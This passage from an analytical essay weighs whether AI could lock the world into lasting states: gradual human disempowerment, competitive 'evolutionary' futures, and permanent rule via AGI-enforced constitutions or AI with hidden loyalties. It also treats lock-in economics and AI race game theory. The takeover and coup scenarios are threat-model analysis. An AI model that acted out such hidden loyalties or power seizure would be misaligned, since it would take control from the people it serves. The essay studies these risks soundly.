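Cheap machines that can replace people would remove this need. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, and workers moved to tasks that machines couldn't do. If AI can do those tasks too, most people would lose their main source of income, and governments could fund themselves by taxing AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, whose governments get their money from oil or similar sources. Such governments depend less on their citizens and can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

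Competition removes those who hold back from automating, such as companies that insist on human approval for every decision and countries that rely on human soldiers and officials. Expectations speed up automation. If students think machines will soon take over a profession, fewer of them train for it, and the resulting shortage gives employers another reason to buy machines.

Kulveit and colleagues think governments, markets and culture could make each other worse as easily as they could correct each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits lobbying for more replacement. Even a well-meant remedy can backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it prevents poverty but leaves citizens dependent on a government that no longer needs them. People might end up richer than today but deciding very little. In a worse outcome, AI businesses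 outbid people for land and energy, and necessities become unaffordable.

Of the four end states, this one has the best argument that people would be drawn into it, because every step relies on an incentive that companies, governments or students already have. The argument that it would last is weaker. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way of ever restoring it, and dependence does not necessarily lead there. Cities depend completely on electricity, for instance, but the power companies don't govern them. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that people might be unable to recover because essential infrastructure could collapse without AI and nobody would have the skills to run it. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance and automated security forces could stop protests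 before they start. Surveillance seems the more serious obstacle, since a society free to organise could relearn lost skills within a generation or two.

The comparison with oil also suggests that countries might not all end up in the same place. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. If AI revenue works like oil revenue, where a country ends up depends a lot on its institutions when the money arrives, so there would be at least two basins of attraction.

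*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. This is a weakness, because a gradual loss leaves time to react. People who have lost a tenth of their influence can still use the rest to interrupt the process. Kulveit and colleagues think intervention is possible, and they suggest taxes on AI revenue and compulsory human oversight of critical decisions. But they expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs companies, the more they gain by getting around it. They say nobody has a plausible, concrete plan for stopping the process.

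*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real chatbot conversations, proposes that people working with AI assistants will outcompete people working alone before AI agents compete with anyone directly. If people with assistants leave value judgements to them, important work could drift away from human values while people still appear to be doing it. The move towards disempowerment would then start sooner. Current chatbot use reveals little about whether disempowerment would last, since a person who relies too much on a chatbot can usually stop, and *Who's in Charge?* describes the Kulveit scenario as more permanent and structural than the patterns it studies.

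### A future that nobody chose

Competition could also take the world in a direction people don't want even if they keep their jobs and their votes. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. The term excludes compromises that leave everybody partly dissatisfied and competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections.

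Assadi's historical example is agriculture. Farmers got more food from an area of land than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew larger and they tended to win fights over territory. After thousands of years, nearly everyone was a farmer, although early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the foragers they replaced. This is the selection between societies that Dafoe described. Assadi finds three things that could stop it.

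A world government could ban an advantageous practice everywhere. Such a government might form if national elites gradually handed power to global bodies, or if one country conquered the rest after a burst of growth. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country that already has 15% to something like 95%.

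Rivals could also coordinate without a government above them. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. They policed the system themselves. States find agreements harder to keep, because they hide their strength from each other and can't bind themselves to honour a promise later. Assadi thinks better lie detection or large deposits that cheats would forfeit might help, though technology could just as well improve deception.

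Defence could also become so much easier than attack that a group could safely ignore its competitors. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andaman Islands, kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

If an evolutionary future is unavoidable without any of these, then its probability has a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

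Someone who gives each factor a probability of one half gets a bound of 12.5%. To get it below 1% with three equal factors, they would have to be more than 78% confident that each condition will hold if the earlier ones fail. These figures assume that humanity survives. The weak point is the clause "if the earlier ones fail". Competition sometimes produces outcomes that people would have chosen anyway. For example, Kulveit and colleagues argue that states invested in public education partly because they needed skilled workers to compete.

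Assadi describes two ways an evolutionary future could last. If technology eventually stops changing, the practice that wins under the final technology keeps winning. Competition could also change what the competitors want. Digital minds that their owners copied and modified for productivity might gradually lose interest in anything but work, and might not want a different future even if they later got the chance to choose one.

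He also mentions evidence against the pull. Many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, apparently at some cost to their economies, and no rival has displaced them as a result. Assadi's explanation is that modern people can make such choices because they live far enough above subsistence, and that technology changes too quickly for selection to catch up. If so, the exponential growth Buterin describes protects the world from this attractor for as long as the growth continues.

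### Rule that never ends

A world government would protect against unwanted competition, but it could also let a few people rule for ever. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, relays three ways in which AI could help a small group to seize power. AI systems could be loyal to one leader rather than to institutions, they could have loyalties that nobody can detect, or the group could have sole access to the best AI for strategy, hacking or weapons.

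These would make coups easier, but that doesn't mean most paths lead to one. MacAskill argues that there is a pull in that direction because people in power usually try to keep it, and very rapid AI progress could turn a small lead into a decisive one. A small lead would not become decisive if laggards could copy the leader quickly enough to stay strong.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that institutions run by AGI could faithfully pursue almost any set of values for millions of years or longer. In the method Forethought outlines, a dominant power writes a constitution and trains an AGI to enforce it. It gives the AGI authority over military and police machines, and stores copies in several places in case of attack. Systems that keep learning may drift from their original goals, so the institution periodically reloads the first version to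 check its successors. Nobody involved has to die of old age, and the rulers can design later generations to agree with them.

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as a large drop in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. A locked-in world can therefore keep changing. If one superpower's victory over another would settle whose values prevail a million years later, that victory is a lock-in event even if the winner's form of government changes many times.

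A regime might not need permanent control at the start. MacAskill imagines rulers who are secure for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Ten such periods would add up to 10,230 years, but the regime could fail in any of them. If it has a 90% chance of surviving each period, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten, and it will eventually fall. If its chance of failure starts at 10% and halves with each period, it has an 81% chance of never falling. So even if the periods keep doubling, the regime can become permanent only if its chance of failure in each period also falls quickly.

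The economist Robin Hanson criticized an earlier form of the argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, written when MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* came out in 2022. He objected that immortality doesn't keep values stable. Companies, cities and nations can outlive all their members and still change what they value, and software never ages but goes wrong as it accumulates changes. He also argued that immortality doesn't produce a takeover, because immortals can compete with each other. Reloading the original AGI partly answers the objection about values, since no city can consult its founders. But reloading works only if the AGI's makers gave it the right goals, and if those goals still have a clear meaning in situations the makers never imagined.

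Hanson's second objection is harder to answer. MacAskill wanted institutions strong enough to limit competition while humanity thought carefully about its values. Hanson replied that such institutions would probably lock in values much faster than competition would. If Hanson is right, an effort to leave one basin could move the world into another, since a body powerful enough to stop every unwanted competitor could use the same power against reformers. MacAskill's more recent proposals include global institutions that expire unless their members renew them. He cites Intelsat, a satellite project that countries founded under interim agreements in the 1960s and later renegotiated. The expiry date worked in that case because Intelsat had no military force it could use to resist it.

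### Attractors in arguments about the far future

Longtermists, who think that improving the far future is a moral priority, use attractors to answer critics who object that the effects of anything people do now will fade. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that some states of the world tend to last extremely long once the world enters them. If two such states differ greatly in value and the world is not yet in either, an action that makes the better one slightly more likely has an effect that doesn't fade. Their usual example of such a pair is extinction and survival.

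Greaves and MacAskill have called these both "attractor states" and "persistent states". "Persistent" is more accurate, because their definition requires only that the world tends to stay in such a state once it gets there. If nearly every path led to the same state, the longtermist argument would fail, because nobody could do much about reaching it. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill therefore looks for effects that could easily have gone the other way, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good the future is. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in the future's value. Determinists and longtermists may both talk about attractors, but determinists mean states that nearly every path leads to, while longtermists mean states that would last but could be avoided.

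Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, models how an effect could wash out. Somebody might prevent a catastrophe only for a later one to destroy the same civilisation, or a civilisation that collapsed might have recovered without help. If events that cancel the difference between the two outcomes happen at a constant rate of r per year, the share of the original effect that remains after t years is

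e^(−rt)

At a rate of 1% a year, half the effect is gone after 69 years, and the effect lasts 100 years on average. At 0.001% a year, it lasts 100,000 years on average. Much of the dispute about lock-in is, in effect, about how small this rate could become. Tarsney concludes that longtermism does well if people simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible assumptions its advantage depends on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

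In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) divide possible futures into a continued status quo, catastrophe, radical technological change and expansion into space. They think the status quo is unlikely to last into the distant future, partly because of slow astronomical changes. This is a reason to expect the world to leave its current state, but not to expect it to settle in any particular new one.

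### A model of the whole world

Tobias Baumann, who studies risks of extreme suffering in the future, has sketched a mathematical model that covers several of the candidates. It describes the world at any time as

s = (p, c, a)

Here p is a list of the shares of power that different value systems have, which add up to 1. The number c runs from 0, where everybody is purely self-interested, to 1, where all cooperate perfectly. The number a runs from 0, where civilisation has no technology or no longer exists, to 1, where every physically possible technology is available. The world then changes from one period to the next according to a rule f:

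s(t+1) = s(t) + f(s(t))

The world stops changing wherever f(s) is zero. Extinction would be a stopping point with a = 0. Permanent rule by one set of values would give that set a share of 1 and the others 0. Power could also stay divided, or the world could cycle or never settle.

Baumann doesn't specify f, which determines where the world goes. As an illustration, suppose there are only two value systems, and the first one's share of power, x, changes each year by k × x × (1 − x), where k is the first system's advantage over the second. Three simple assumptions about k lead to quite different futures.

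| Assumption about the advantage | Start at 40% | Start at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| The first system always has the same advantage (k = 0.02) | Rises towards 100% | Rises towards 100% |
| Others unite against whoever is ahead (k = 0.1 × (0.5 − x)) | Settles at 50% | Settles at 50% |
| Power brings more power (k = 0.1 × (x − 0.5)) | Falls towards 0% | Rises towards 100% |

A determinist has the top row in mind, and Buterin's warning about several attractors fits the bottom one. Historians could find examples of all three. Gradual disempowerment is hard to express in the model because p measures the power of values, not of people. If humans lost all their influence to machines that shared their values, p would stay the same.

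Baumann finds it hard to see how values could become fixed in the foreseeable future. He also doubts that civilisation must ever settle into one state, since life has evolved for billions of years without reaching an equilibrium. MacAskill answers this kind of doubt by comparing civilisation to a ball that rolls over hills but eventually comes to rest in a valley. He suggests that civilisation could settle as inventors run out of things to discover, rulers with advanced AI make fewer mistakes, and rivals disappear or can no longer attack. He thinks AGI could bring many of the relevant technologies within years or decades. If invention instead continues for thousands of years, even a constitution enforced by AI would have to survive many disturbances that its designers could not foresee.

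## Models of lock-in and of the direction of invention

We cannot rerun history to see whether a civilisation would settle in the same state, but economists can model a simpler case, a market in which two technologies compete. Their models show when a modest effort can decide the outcome and when people can stop making that effort.

### Why a small lead can decide a market

Many technologies become more useful as more people adopt them, because engineers learn from experience and people want what others already use. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. Brian Arthur, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), showed that increasing returns can leave an economy with a technology that nobody could have predicted would win and that may not be the best one. The economy is then locked in, meaning that leaving its present path has become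 very costly or impossible.

In Arthur's model, buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and each makes a permanent choice between technology A and technology B. Half prefer A and half prefer B. In a numerical example from *Path Dependence*, by the economic historian Douglas Puffert, a buyer's preferred technology is initially worth 10 units to that buyer and the other is worth 8. Each adoption adds 0.1 units to that technology's value for all later buyers.

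If A leads by 10 adopters, its popularity gives it one extra unit of value over B, which is not enough to win over people who prefer B by two units. At a lead of 20, the extra value equals their preference for B, so they are indifferent. If indifferent people follow the majority, everyone chooses A from then on.

Until somebody reaches that point, the lead rises or falls by one with each buyer, like a gambler's winnings on a series of coin tosses. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats it as a random walk between two points of no return. If A leads by x, its chance of winning is

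(x + 20) / 40

Starting from a tie, A wins 50% of the time, and the contest lasts 400 buyers on average. With a head start of 10, A wins 75% of the time. An observer who knew every buyer's tastes, but not the order in which the buyers would arrive, could predict that one technology would take the whole market but not which one.

Lock-in depends on increasing returns. In an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur also considered technologies that become less attractive as they spread, such as hydroelectric power, where builders use up the best dam sites first. Buyers then switch to whichever technology is behind, and the two share the market equally whatever order buyers arrive in. The outcome of that market is therefore fixed in advance, as a determinist would expect, but under increasing returns it is not.

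The example can also show what it costs to change the outcome. Suppose a government wants A to win. It pays each buyer just enough that even those who prefer B choose A, and stops once A leads by 20.

| Position when payments begin | Buyers paid | First payment | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leads by 10 | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Tie | 20 | 2 | 21 |
| B leads by 20 | 40 | 4 | 82 |
| B leads by 100 | 120 | 12 | 726 |

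Waiting until B leads by 100 makes the job about 35 times as expensive as starting from a tie, because the government has to pay more people and give each of them more. At that point, even people who started out preferring A prefer B by 8 units, so a payment of 7 would not change anyone's choice, however long it continued.

In 1983 Arthur advised governments with a clear favourite to tilt the process towards it at the outset. But that is when people know least about the technologies, so a government that pushes early may lock in the wrong one. Arthur also pointed out that exploring many unproven technologies is expensive.

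### Did the wrong keyboard win?

Arthur also described a case in which, unlike in the example above, one technology would be better for everyone if enough people adopted it. Technology A is worth 10 to every buyer at first and B only 4, but each adoption adds 0.1 to A's value and 0.3 to B's. A would be worth 19 after 90 adoptions, and B would be worth 31 after the same number. Every buyer still chooses A, because it is worth more at the time, so B never gets the adopters it needs to improve.

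The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that somebody usually has a reason to prevent the worse technology from winning. A company that owned B could sell it below cost at first. In this example, it would have to give buyers 63 units in total before B was worth 10 and could compete without the subsidy. It could then raise prices and earn the money back by about the fortieth buyer. So the worse technology wins only if nobody foresees B's improvement, or if nobody can own enough of B to profit from it.

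The argument over real cases of lock-in has centred on the QWERTY keyboard. Paul David argued in 1985 that QWERTY won largely because typing schools and manuals happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on it first. Offices bought QWERTY machines because they could find typists, and typists learned QWERTY because offices had the machines. David thought this had shut out a better keyboard, which August Dvorak introduced in the 1930s.

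In a 1983 paper, Arthur repeated a report that the Dvorak keyboard was 35% faster than QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis showed in 1990 that the experiments behind the more dramatic claims were dubious, and cited ergonomic studies that put the advantage at no more than 2–6%. Puffert cites an estimate of about 10% from the ergonomics expert Donald Norman. Even a 10% gain would probably not repay the cost of retraining everybody, so Liebowitz and Margolis seem to be right that the market did not miss a profitable switch.

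But a keyboard can be good enough and still have won by chance. Determinism about keyboards would be false if another layout could have won, even one exactly as good as QWERTY. The evidence on whether one could have is limited. Puffert, who belongs to the path-dependence camp, points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's account of the typing schools. They suggested that rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but did not show that any did so when it mattered.

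Railways are a better example. More than half of the world's track has rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, because George Stephenson had worked with that width on a mining tramway near Newcastle. His rivals for the contract to build the Liverpool and Manchester Railway proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Many engineers today would choose a wider gauge if they were starting again, though they don't think conversion is worth the cost. Railways would probably have been built without Stephenson, whose habits determined only the width of the track.

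Lock-in can also end abruptly. British railways carried coal in tiny wagons until the middle of the twentieth century, although, by one historian's estimate, larger ones would have cut operating costs by about 56%. Collieries owned many of the wagons, and regulations obliged the railways either to haul them or to compensate the owners. The savings would have come only after most of the small wagons had gone, so no railway could profit from replacing them on its own. Parliament solved the problem after the Second World War by nationalising both the railways and the collieries, and the small wagons soon went.

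### What pulls research in one direction

Arthur's buyers choose between technologies that others have already invented. Economists who study directed technical change ask what inventors choose to work on. Their central model comes from Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), and concerns clean and dirty energy. In each period, scientists decide which of the two to improve, and they go where they expect more profit. The ratio of expected profits is

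Π_c/Π_d = (η_c/η_d) × (p_c/p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_c/L_d) × (A_c/A_d)

The letters c and d stand for clean and dirty. Π is the expected profit from research, η the chance that a research project succeeds, p the price of each sector's output, L its number of workers, and A the quality of the machines left by earlier inventors. The constant α is the weight of machines in production, about one third. Scientists work on clean technology if the ratio is high enough and on dirty technology if it is low enough.

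Two of these terms favour whichever technology is ahead. A sector with more workers is a bigger market for new machines, and a 10% improvement to a good machine earns its inventor more than the same improvement to a poor one. The price term favours the backward sector, which produces less and so can charge more for its output.

Which effect is stronger depends on how readily buyers switch. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, ε. If ε is 3, a 1% rise in the relative price of dirty energy cuts its use relative to clean energy by about 3%. Once prices and employment have adjusted, the quality gap affects the profit ratio (apart from a correction for the current period's research) by a factor of

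(A_c/A_d)^((1−α)(ε−1))

Suppose dirty machines are twice as good as clean ones. If ε is 3, research on clean technology earns about 40% as much as research on dirty technology. If ε is 10, it earns less than 2% as much. If ε is 0.5, which means people need both kinds of energy together and can't easily swap one for the other, clean research earns 26% more than dirty research, and scientists work on whichever technology is behind.

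With close substitutes, then, success attracts more research, and dirty technology pulls further ahead. The same process can favour clean technology once it has caught up. A government can subsidise clean research until scientists would choose it anyway, and then stop. Acemoglu and colleagues found that how much a temporary subsidy achieves depends on ε.

| Elasticity of substitution (with α = 1/3) | Research after the subsidy ends | Dirty production in the long run |
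|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Returns to both technologies | Keeps growing |
| Between 1 and 1.5 | Stays with clean technology | Keeps growing |
| 1.5 or more | Stays with clean technology | Stops growing |

A temporary subsidy can prevent an environmental disaster only in the bottom row, and only if the environment is in good enough condition when the policy begins. In the middle row, clean technology makes the economy richer, and the richer economy still uses more dirty energy, so preventing disaster takes permanent regulation. In the top row, preventing disaster means giving up long-run growth.

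"Temporary" can mean decades. If clean machines improve by 2% a year while dirty ones stand still, a twofold gap takes 35 years to close, and each year of delay beforehand adds about another year. In simulations by Acemoglu and colleagues, clean sources take 30 years to reach 90% of energy inputs if ε is 10, and more than a century if it is 3. They did not estimate ε, but argued that it should be high because electricity does the same work whatever its source.

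Arthur concluded that lock-in is hard to change with standard taxes and subsidies. This is compatible with the other model's result, because a subsidy works in either model if it is large enough and lasts long enough.

### The car industry as a test

Economists can use energy prices to test whether inventors respond this way. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), studied the car industry. They classed patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and those for internal combustion engines as dirty. To exclude trivial inventions, they counted only those patented in all three of the United States, Europe and Japan. That left 6,419 clean and 18,652 dirty patents between 1978 and 2005.

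Aghion and colleagues compared firms exposed to different fuel prices, because many things change along with the oil price and comparing years alone would prove little about the effect of fuel prices. Countries tax fuel differently and carmakers sell in different countries, so a rise in American fuel tax matters more to a firm that expects to sell mostly in America. For each of 3,412 patent holders, they calculated an average fuel price across countries, weighted by where the holder had patented before 1986, and then followed its inventions from 1986 to 2005.

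Firms that faced a 10% higher fuel price filed about 10% more clean patents the next year and about 6% fewer dirty ones. A firm's past patents also predicted its later ones. A firm with a 10% larger stock of dirty patents later filed about 5.6% more dirty patents but only 1.4% more clean ones. A 10% larger stock of clean patents was associated with about 3% more clean patents. Firms also produced more clean inventions if their inventors lived in countries where other firms were doing so.

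This is good evidence that people can redirect research in a large, competitive, global industry. A later review, *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, finds ample evidence elsewhere that innovation responds to energy prices. The car study is weaker evidence that the new direction would last without the policy. It measured how firms responded to prices they were paying at the time, and the pull of past work was stronger for dirty technology than for clean. Government research subsidies, the main policy tool in the theoretical model, had no detectable effect in the study.

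Some of the dirty patents made petrol engines more efficient. Aghion and colleagues call these patents "grey" because they could raise or lower total emissions. A more efficient engine burns less fuel per mile, but it also makes petrol cars cheaper to run, so people may buy and drive more of them.

### Has AI already narrowed?

AI research has the conditions for lock-in. Researchers had worked out many of the ideas behind deep learning, which trains networks of artificial neurons on large amounts of data, by the 1980s. The method became practical only in the 2010s, partly because the powerful graphics chips that companies had developed for video games happened to suit it. In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker called this the hardware lottery, meaning that an idea can win because it fits the available machines rather than because it is better than its rivals. Deep learning's success then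 brought investment in more data, skills and specialized chips, which made it harder for other approaches to compete.

In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2022), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos used software to sort AI preprints (papers posted online before journal publication) by topic and then calculated how varied the topics were. They found that the diversity of topics had stopped growing in recent years. Research that involved companies was less varied than academic research but more influential, and it concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and computing power.

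Those figures predate ChatGPT, and stagnating diversity is not the same as lock-in. Researchers may have converged on deep learning because it works best. Later evidence does show that control has become concentrated. In 2023, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. An academic who suspects that another design would be safer therefore can't easily test it at the scale of the leading models.

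Such a design would be like technology B in Arthur's second example, worse today but perhaps much better after years of work that nobody is paid to do. But users would not have to retrain for a new kind of AI, as they would for a new keyboard. They could ask it the same questions in plain English, so a single rich company could switch without waiting for the rest of the world. The obstacles are mostly in the suppliers' chips, software and expertise.

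AI might strengthen or weaken those obstacles. Schieferdecker argues in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) that new path dependencies arise as AI agents take over the planning, writing and testing of software, because whoever controls the AI systems and infrastructure controls how people make software. But these agents can also rewrite software, and if they could cheaply adapt existing programs to a different chip or kind of model, switching would cost less than it does now.

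Lock-in can also favour the better outcome. An early law or safety standard, for example, can become as hard to change as a railway gauge. *Why do we need social singularity?* lists lock-in among the social processes that could divert AI from the path that current trends suggest.

Buterin's choice of direction is also partly separate from the choice of method. Companies can build both an office assistant and an unsupervised agent from the same underlying model, as the Automaton showed. So even if AI were completely locked in to deep learning, most of what he wants to choose would still be open.

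### Are safe and unsafe AI substitutes?

Bostrom proposed in 2002 that people try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, a policy he called differential technological development. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues later distinguished several ways a technology can protect people, and the economic model has different implications for each.

Some protective technologies replace the dangerous one, as solar power replaces coal. The result of Acemoglu and colleagues applies directly to these technologies, so a temporary push could have a permanent effect.

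Others make the dangerous technology safer to use, as brakes do for cars. Much AI safety research does this. Companies have a commercial reason to pay for some of it, because customers don't want an agent that ignores instructions. But the research doesn't draw buyers away from powerful AI, and may well attract them to it. As with the grey patents, the total effect is uncertain, because each system becomes less dangerous but people use more systems in riskier ways. The research is still useful, but a burst of funding for it can't be expected to turn the industry towards a different kind of AI.

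Defences reduce the harm a dangerous technology can do but leave the technology itself alone. They are the core of Buterin's defensive acceleration, which he first set out in November 2023 and which includes protection against pandemics, more secure software and better ways of checking information. Better air filters won't lead anyone to stop designing pathogens, so they don't start a self-sustaining shift in research. But a filter keeps working after the subsidy that paid for it ends. The programme's weakness is that attackers keep improving, and if AI capability grows exponentially, defenders will have to keep upgrading. There is also little money to be made from protecting everyone, particularly against pandemics.

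Acemoglu has applied his ideas about direction to AI and jobs. With David Autor and Simon Johnson, most recently in 2026, he has argued for AI that makes workers' skills more valuable, especially by creating new tasks for them. An example would be a tool that lets electricians diagnose faults that previously only a specialist could find. They think companies invest too little in such tools and too much in automation, partly because of taxes. Acemoglu and two other colleagues estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% but software and equipment at about 5%.

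AI that replaces workers and AI that assists them are often close substitutes for an employer, who mainly wants the work done. This suggests that policy could tip research towards AI that assists workers. However, the model assumes that progress in one technology does little to advance the other, just as a better coal furnace does little to improve solar panels. Acemoglu and colleagues allowed for some sharing of knowledge, but the two kinds of AI share much of it, because developers can build both on the same AI model.

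If the two lines of research shared all their knowledge, neither could fall behind, so A_c/A_d would never change and research would follow current prices and markets. Nobody would have to hurry to redirect research, because no gap would be widening, but researchers would return to their earlier work as soon as a subsidy ended. Lock-in and lasting redirection therefore both depend on knowledge that doesn't transfer. In AI, knowledge probably transfers only in part, since a company that spends years training agents to work alone learns things that are of little use for designing a good assistant.

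The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed stricter limits in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would let companies build powerful tools with one or two of these properties, but not all three, and would enforce this with legal liability and limits on compute. For instance, he would allow a program that predicts protein shapes, because it is highly capable at only one task and does not act on its own.

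Whether such tools can replace fully autonomous systems depends on the job, and they are likely to be the weakest substitutes where autonomy is most profitable. A narrow program that predicts protein structures serves a chemist who needs one as well as a more general system would. But a company that wants software written overnight is paying for work that doesn't need a person, so a tool that waits for someone to approve each step is a poor replacement.

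Competition can weaken it further. Puffert describes farmers who would like to control pests with predatory insects but can't, because chemicals drifting from neighbouring fields kill the insects. Each farmer might be content to use insects if the neighbours did too. A company that keeps people in charge of its AI could be in a similar position if its rivals don't. Aguirre's limits would apply to all of them and would not expire. The model supports this kind of permanent policy when substitution is too weak for a temporary one to work.

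Economists could measure some of this. If a new rule made autonomous agents 10% more expensive relative to supervised tools, and buyers responded by increasing their use of tools relative to agents by a third, ε would be about 3. There doesn't seem to be a published estimate for AI, and a single number would probably hide large differences between uses. The threshold of 1.5 comes from a model of energy, so it is at best a rough guide for AI.

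A high ε would still not show that the climate model's conclusions apply to AI, because the harms differ. In the climate model, damage depends on how much dirty energy people use, so a world that gets 90% of its energy from clean sources is much safer than one that gets 10%. If one autonomous system could do irreversible damage, a world in which 90% of AI is of the safer kind might still be unsafe. Against that danger, good substitutes would help mainly by making a ban easier to accept, because people would give up less.

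## Models of a race between developers

Limits like Aguirre's work only if they cover every serious developer, and developers asked to stop usually answer that the others would carry on. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, summarizes this answer as "if we don't build it, then they will" and disputes it.

Each developer can say this truthfully even though all of them together could stop, just as no single voter decides a large election. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on other people's choices, call a situation an equilibrium if nobody could do better by changing only their own choice, and a race can be an equilibrium even if every developer in it dislikes it.

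### The same dangers, two different games

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, gives the example of two countries that could each build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Each country thinks the chance of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly.

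Carlsmith puts no numbers on the outcomes in which humanity survives, but a payoff table needs some. Here, extinction is worth 0 and a world led by one's own country is worth 100. If both countries go slowly, the surviving world is worth the average of a world led by one country and a world led by the other. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first.

If each country thinks a world led by its rival would be as bad as extinction, going slowly together is worth 90% of 50, or 45, while racing alone is worth 50% of 100, or 50. Each cell shows A's result first and B's second.

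| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 45, 45 | 0, 50 |
| A races | 50, 0 | 25, 25 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whether B pauses (50 against 45) or races (25 against 0), and the same goes for B. Both therefore race and end up with 25 each, although both would prefer the 45 they would get from a joint pause. Assurance doesn't help, since A would race even if it were certain that B would pause. To make a joint pause stable, somebody would have to be able to detect a country that races alone and penalize it by more than 5 points.

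Now suppose that each country gives a world led by its rival 40 points instead of 0.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 63, 63 | 16, 50 |
| A races | 50, 16 | 33, 33 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. If B races, A should still race, since racing gives it 33 points and pausing only 16. But if B pauses, A should pause too, because it would lose 13 points by racing. A should pause if it thinks B is more than about 57% likely to pause, so a credible promise to pause could end the race without any penalty.

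The dangers are the same in both tables, which differ only in the countries' opinions of each other. On these assumptions, the game changes once a world led by the rival is worth more than about 11 points.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then disputes it. It cautions readers to trust only the order of the numbers in such payoff tables. The order is enough to identify the game, but the assurance a country needs that its rival will pause also depends on the sizes of the numbers. For example, if a world in which B wins is worth 60 points to A, A should pause once B is at least 37% likely to pause.

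Carlsmith thinks some cases could be easier than a stag hunt, because if a second racer adds enough risk, slowing down may be best whatever the other side does. But a government that sees no danger is a harder case than those in either table. If it believes there is no risk of extinction, racing together is worth exactly as much to it as pausing together, so it gains nothing from an agreement, and its rival's promises won't persuade it to pause.

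### Racing to the Precipice

In the best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and can choose any safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk depends only on the winner's safety level.

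A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When the parameter µ is high, skill matters much more than haste.

Take two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, neither of which knows how capable anyone is. Suppose that both choose s = 0.8. If one of them cuts its safety to 0.79, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 51%. That is worth 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. In return, its AI becomes slightly less likely to work in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which costs 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The cut pays, and the other team reasons the same way. They stop cutting at s = 0.5, where the gain and the cost are equal. In general they stop at

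s = µ / (e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1.

If both teams choose a safety level of s = 0.5, each has a 25% chance of success, because it wins the race half the time and its AI then works half the time. If both kept full safety, each would have a 50% chance. The same team wins either way, because both cut safety by the same amount and the more capable one stays ahead.

The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give the following risks of disaster.

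| Case | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Enmity of 0.5 instead of 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Skill matters more (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

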